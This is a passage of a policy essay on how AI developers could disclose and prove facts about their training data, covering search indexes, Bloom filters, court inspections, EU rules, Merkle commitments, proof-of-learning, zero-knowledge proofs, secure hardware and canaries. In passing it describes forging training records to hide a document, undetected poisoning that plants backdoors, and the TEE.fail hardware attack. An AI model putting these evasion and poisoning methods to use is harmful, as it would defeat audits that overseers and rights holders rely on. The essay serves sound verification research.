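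The materiality overlay would be a mistake for training data. If developers could skip any required field they considered immaterial, readers would again not know what a blank meant. A developer that searched for a benchmark and found no matches can write "none found", which is brief and useful to an evaluator.

The required fields would probably produce most of the useful disclosure, since they leave the least to a developer's judgement and are the easiest to enforce. Companies' annual reports became longer and more repetitive even though the companies already had both specific and general duties, so adding a general duty won't produce candid summaries by itself. It would mainly help against half-truths. An employee who knew that a published answer was misleading could report a specific violation to the regulator, which is difficult under a law that requires only a "high-level summary".

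Some material facts are also trade secrets, and others, such as a list of the virology papers a filter removed, could be dangerous to publish. Developers would be tempted to call such facts immaterial. A law could remove that temptation by treating materiality and secrecy as separate questions, as the Court did in *Basic*. Developers would then acknowledge that these facts are material and disclose them in confidence to a regulator or an approved evaluator.

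## Confidential access and proof that a disclosure is true

A regulator that receives a confidential list of a developer's data sources learns more than the public does, but still has to take the developer's word that the list is accurate and complete. Some methods let outsiders examine a corpus more closely without making it public. Others prove statements about a corpus, though a proven statement can still be too vague to be useful.

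### Searching an open corpus

Search tools for training data depend on an index. The index in *Infini-gram* (2024) covers a trillion tokens and sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so a computer can find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of index to trace a model's answers to its training data. Given an answer from an Olmo model, the tool finds the passages that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. For one Olmo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens from all training stages in about 4.5 seconds. In one example, the model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tool found a line of its calculation in the post-training data.

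As the team warns, a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same thing elsewhere. Small edits also hide matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each renamed variable breaks the match.

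Storage is no longer a serious obstacle. The compressed index that Xu and colleagues built takes up 44% as much space as the text, and they estimate that one machine could index all of Common Crawl in 1,200 days, or 1,500 machines in 19 hours. But anyone who has the index can reconstruct the text from it, so publishing the index amounts to publishing the corpus. A developer could keep the index private and answer searches itself, but it would then see every query and could give false answers.

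### Membership indexes without the text

In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) propose that developers publish a Bloom filter, which lets outsiders check whether a passage is in the training corpus. The filter stores no text, only a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each passage in the corpus, several hash functions each choose a position in the row, and the developer sets those bits to 1. To check a passage, an outsider computes its positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the passage was never added. If all of them are 1, the passage is probably there, although other passages may have set the same bits by chance.

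A filter that stores n passages in m bits using k hash functions gives a false match with probability of about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k. Marone and Van Durme's filter for the Pile uses about 14 bits per passage. With ten hash functions, close to the best choice, the formula gives 0.0012, near the one in 1,000 they report.

The filter divides the corpus into pieces of 50 characters. A query moves a 50-character window along the text one character at a time, so a text of 1,000 characters produces 951 windows and, on average, about one false match. A single match is therefore almost no evidence that the text is in the corpus. If the corpus contains the whole text word for word, the query produces at least 19 matches spaced exactly 50 characters apart. The chance of finding even three false matches in a row with that spacing is about one in a million.

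The filter takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the text. At that ratio, a filter for Olmo 3's main mix would need about 0.7 terabytes. Outsiders can download a filter and use it offline, so the owner of a secret test could check the training data for its questions without showing them to the developer. Marone and Van Durme used their filter to find that the Pile contains a complete document from a 2020 translation test.

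A filter misses paraphrases and can't show where a passage came from. It also protects privacy only partly. Someone who knew all of a 50-character piece except the last four digits of a phone number could try all 10,000 possibilities and would get the true number along with about ten false ones. Outsiders also can't tell from the filter whether the developer added the whole corpus to it.

### Inspection by litigants, regulators and researchers

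Lawsuits have let some outsiders see secret training data. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let authors who were suing it inspect training data at its San Francisco office. Their lawyers and experts had to sign confidentiality agreements and work on a secured computer with no internet connection.

In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI provided virtual machines instead, and experts for the newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching them. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the search results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the file names and folders, so it could not serve as evidence of where OpenAI had used the articles. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account.

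Unlike most evaluators, litigants can question staff under oath, and a judge can punish false answers. But litigants in copyright cases search for their own works, so they are unlikely to look for leaked test questions or virus protocols. Their findings also stay confidential unless they appear in a public filing or ruling. For example, a June 2025 ruling in a case against Anthropic revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books.

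The EU's AI Office can see more than the public summaries. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, developers fill in a Model Documentation Form and give it to the AI Office on request. Developers use it to describe how they obtained, selected and processed their data, which models and methods produced synthetic data, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and bias. These answers would help the AI Office assess bias and provenance much more than the public summary does. But the form has no field for leaked test questions, and it is still a description (level 1) that the AI Office would need other powers to check. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, though the Act requires similar documentation from companies that don't sign.

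Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives researchers a right of access to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data to study risks such as disinformation. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data, often in a secure environment. The platform can object that this would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but must then propose another way to give access.

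A similar rule for training data could let a bias researcher study a private corpus and publish percentages without releasing any documents. The regulator, rather than the developer, would decide who gets access. Enforcement would still matter. In December 2025, for example, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public.

### Committing to a corpus before training

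An inspector also needs to know that the corpus they are shown is the one the developer used. The developer can start by committing to the corpus. It hashes every document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single short code remains, called a Merkle root. If it publishes the root before training, it can't later change a document without producing a different root.

To show that a document is in the committed corpus, the developer supplies the document and one hash from each level of pairing. For the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's main mix, that means 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte. The root reveals nothing about the other documents. Because the root is dated, the committed corpus can't contain questions from a test an evaluator writes afterwards. The developer could still commit to one corpus and train on another, so an auditor also needs evidence from the training run.

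### Checking the training record

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that developers save a model's weights at intervals during training. An auditor could then rerun a few stretches of the training and check that each leads from one saved version to the next. The original aim was to prove who had trained a model.

Attackers soon found ways to fake these records. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented fakes that took less computation and were more reliable than earlier ones, and concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without understanding the training process better. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) is more worrying for data disclosure. It showed that a developer can use its real training record to forge one that leaves out a particular document but ends in almost the same model, then offer the forgery as evidence that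 it never used the document.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol that makes such forgeries harder. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. In this protocol, a hash of the dataset determines both. Changing one character of the dataset produces a completely different order, so a false dataset won't fit the saved weights. A model is also briefly better at predicting text it has just seen, so the auditor can test 1% of the declared data against the saved weights to tell whether the developer trained on the data when it said it did.

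This test can't detect undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't have the text. When the researchers added undeclared program code equal to 5% of one stretch of training, the test didn't detect it. But the weights had moved unusually far in that stretch, and repeating that part of the training exposed the addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also requires the auditor to see the data, code and weights, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training.

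The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every training step and repeats a random 1% of steps. When Liu and Sharma spread undeclared text evenly through a run, the system caught almost every addition large enough to poison a model. It would be less likely to catch text concentrated in a few steps. If a developer cheats in s steps, the chance that the system repeats at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^s, which is 92% for 250 steps but 1% for a single step. One step in a large run can hold all 250 documents like those Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, although later training might weaken the effect. The practical version also depends on a recording program that runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with it.

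### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can show that they did a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data, such as how many of a benchmark's questions it contains, and receive each result with a proof that it is correct.

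This would solve the access problem and much of the truth problem, but the proofs are very slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a common fine-tuning method takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, 10,000 steps would take about four weeks to prove. They list a faster system, from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), at 17 to 31 seconds per step. Both systems prove the training of a small set of added weights, which is far less work than pretraining.

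Developers can save time by proving less. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test passages, then proves the model's score on them. This prevents the developer from adjusting the model to the auditor's selection. But the proof doesn't show which data the model learned from, so if the auditor picks an old public test, the training corpus may already have included the questions.

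*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed proving only a random sample of training steps. The developer would publish the Merkle root of its data before training, and an auditor's device would record traffic between the computers so that the developer couldn't invent a training run. The developer could also prove that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the data, which would let outsiders check a claim about filtering hazardous text. This proof would be only as good as the classifier, and some classifiers that did well on labelled examples have failed on real web pages.

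Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working version could exist in about three years, but they list 13 unsolved problems. The design covers only the pretraining of models that use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Several of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models.

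### Secure hardware

Some processors can encrypt the data they are working on so that even the machine's operator can't read it. They can also sign a statement of which software they loaded. An auditor could approve a training program that hashes every file it reads, and the signed statement would show that the developer ran that program.

Speed used to be a major drawback. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training on four secured Nvidia chips took 8.68 times as long on average as training without the protection. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of only 10 to 13% on eight newer chips. The two tests used different models and software, so the chips may not explain the whole improvement.

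Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, did not test whether the protection is secure. SecurityWeek describes an attack, TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys. With those keys, an attacker could also get around Nvidia's protection and run AI software outside it. The attack requires physical access to the machine. That requirement helps protect a customer who rents computers from a cloud company, but not an auditor checking a developer that owns its data centre, because the developer has that access and is the party that might cheat.

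| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing 1% of the data against saved weights | 124 million parameters in the main experiments | About 1.3% of training compute, plus any repeated stretches |
| Recording every step and repeating 1% | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the plain step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | 13 billion | 131 seconds per 512-token passage, for the parts covered |
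| Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled pretraining steps | None | 2 to 10% added to training, estimated |
| Secure hardware | About 43 billion | 10 to 13% |

Among the methods in the table that researchers have built, the practical ones require trust in a chip maker, a recording program or an auditor who sees everything. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require this trust, but they are still far too slow for a full training run.

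### Canaries and marked data

Rights holders can collect some evidence without the developer's help, but *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference is a poor way to do so. To measure how often the method wrongly indicates that a text was used, a rights holder would need to test it on the same model trained without that text, and no such model exists.

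A random canary avoids this problem. Suppose a novelist writes 1,000 nonsense sentences, picks one at random, hides it on her website and keeps the other 999 private. If the developer never trained on that page, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model assigns the hidden sentence the highest probability of the 1,000. The novelist knows this false-alarm rate because she made the random choice herself. Watermarks use a similar idea, with small marks spread across many texts or images.

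The novelist has to plant the canary before the crawler collects her pages, and the developer's filters may remove it as nonsense. She also needs access to the model's probabilities. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) reports that tests for marked data are much less reliable when an owner has marked few examples or the developer has since adapted the model. False claims are also a problem when many owners test the same model. If 10,000 novelists ran the one-in-1,000 test on a model that had used none of their pages, about ten of them would wrongly conclude that it had.

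### Proving that nothing else was used

A successful canary test shows that the novelist's page was in the corpus, but no comparable test shows that a developer's list of sources is complete. Shen and colleagues call these two questions precision (whether the developer used what it listed) and recall (whether it listed everything it used). An auditor can check precision by looking for a listed document's effect on the model, but checking recall requires ruling out documents that nobody has named.

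A complete proof would have to account for every change to the weights, starting from their random initial values. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains first on private data and then on an approved public dataset. A perfect record of the second run would contain no information about the first. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes how to prove that a developer did not use a given dataset among the questions that still need research.

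Auditors could compare the computing power a developer used with the amount its declared training should have needed. This might expose a large secret run, but a small one would fall within the margin of error. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, an error of 1% could hide 100 billion undeclared tokens, as many as in Olmo 3's midtraining stage.

Even a perfect record of the training run can't show what the models that wrote the synthetic data were trained on. So to judge whether a disclosure is complete, outsiders will have to rely largely on signed statements, penalties for false statements, and employees willing to report false statements.

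### The risk of a single inspector

Publishing a corpus can expose personal data, copyrighted text, trade secrets and dangerous material. OLMoTrace notes that even a search tool makes such content easier to find. Confidential access reduces all these risks, although an inspector can still leak a secret or later work for a competitor.

The public then depends on the inspector's skill, budget and independence. If the AI Office reviewed a developer's form and found nothing wrong, outsiders couldn't tell whether the data was fine or the review was superficial. Open corpora let people look for problems that no official has asked about. Thiel found the abuse images in LAION-5B, and Spiesberger and colleagues found the test puzzles in Olmo 3's data, without needing anyone's permission.

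Several inspectors with different interests would reduce this dependence. A regulator could also require each inspector to publish their questions and the numerical answers, such as the number of test questions found in the corpus. A second inspector could use a Merkle root to confirm that the developer was showing the same corpus as before, and then repeat the first inspector's work.

### What openness has cost

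Developers that name or publish their data have given plaintiffs evidence. Meta's 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model named Books3, a collection of pirated books, and authors who sued the company cited that disclosure. The paper on Llama 2, published in July 2023, mentioned only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". In 2025 two authors sued Apple after it disclosed that its OpenELM models used a public dataset that included Books3.

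Non-profits have faced claims too. Authors sued EleutherAI, which made the Pile, in 2023 but later dropped it from the case. A photographer sued LAION in Hamburg over its image links. The court ruled for LAION in 2024, but the small organisation still had to defend itself.

Secrecy makes lawsuits slower and more expensive for plaintiffs, though it doesn't prevent them, as OpenAI's court cases show. Open developers have to withdraw and clean datasets when someone finds a problem, as LAION did, and their models can look more contaminated than ones that nobody can check.

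These costs fall on the developers that volunteer the most information. If a law required every developer to name its public datasets, a company would no longer gain a legal advantage by keeping quiet.
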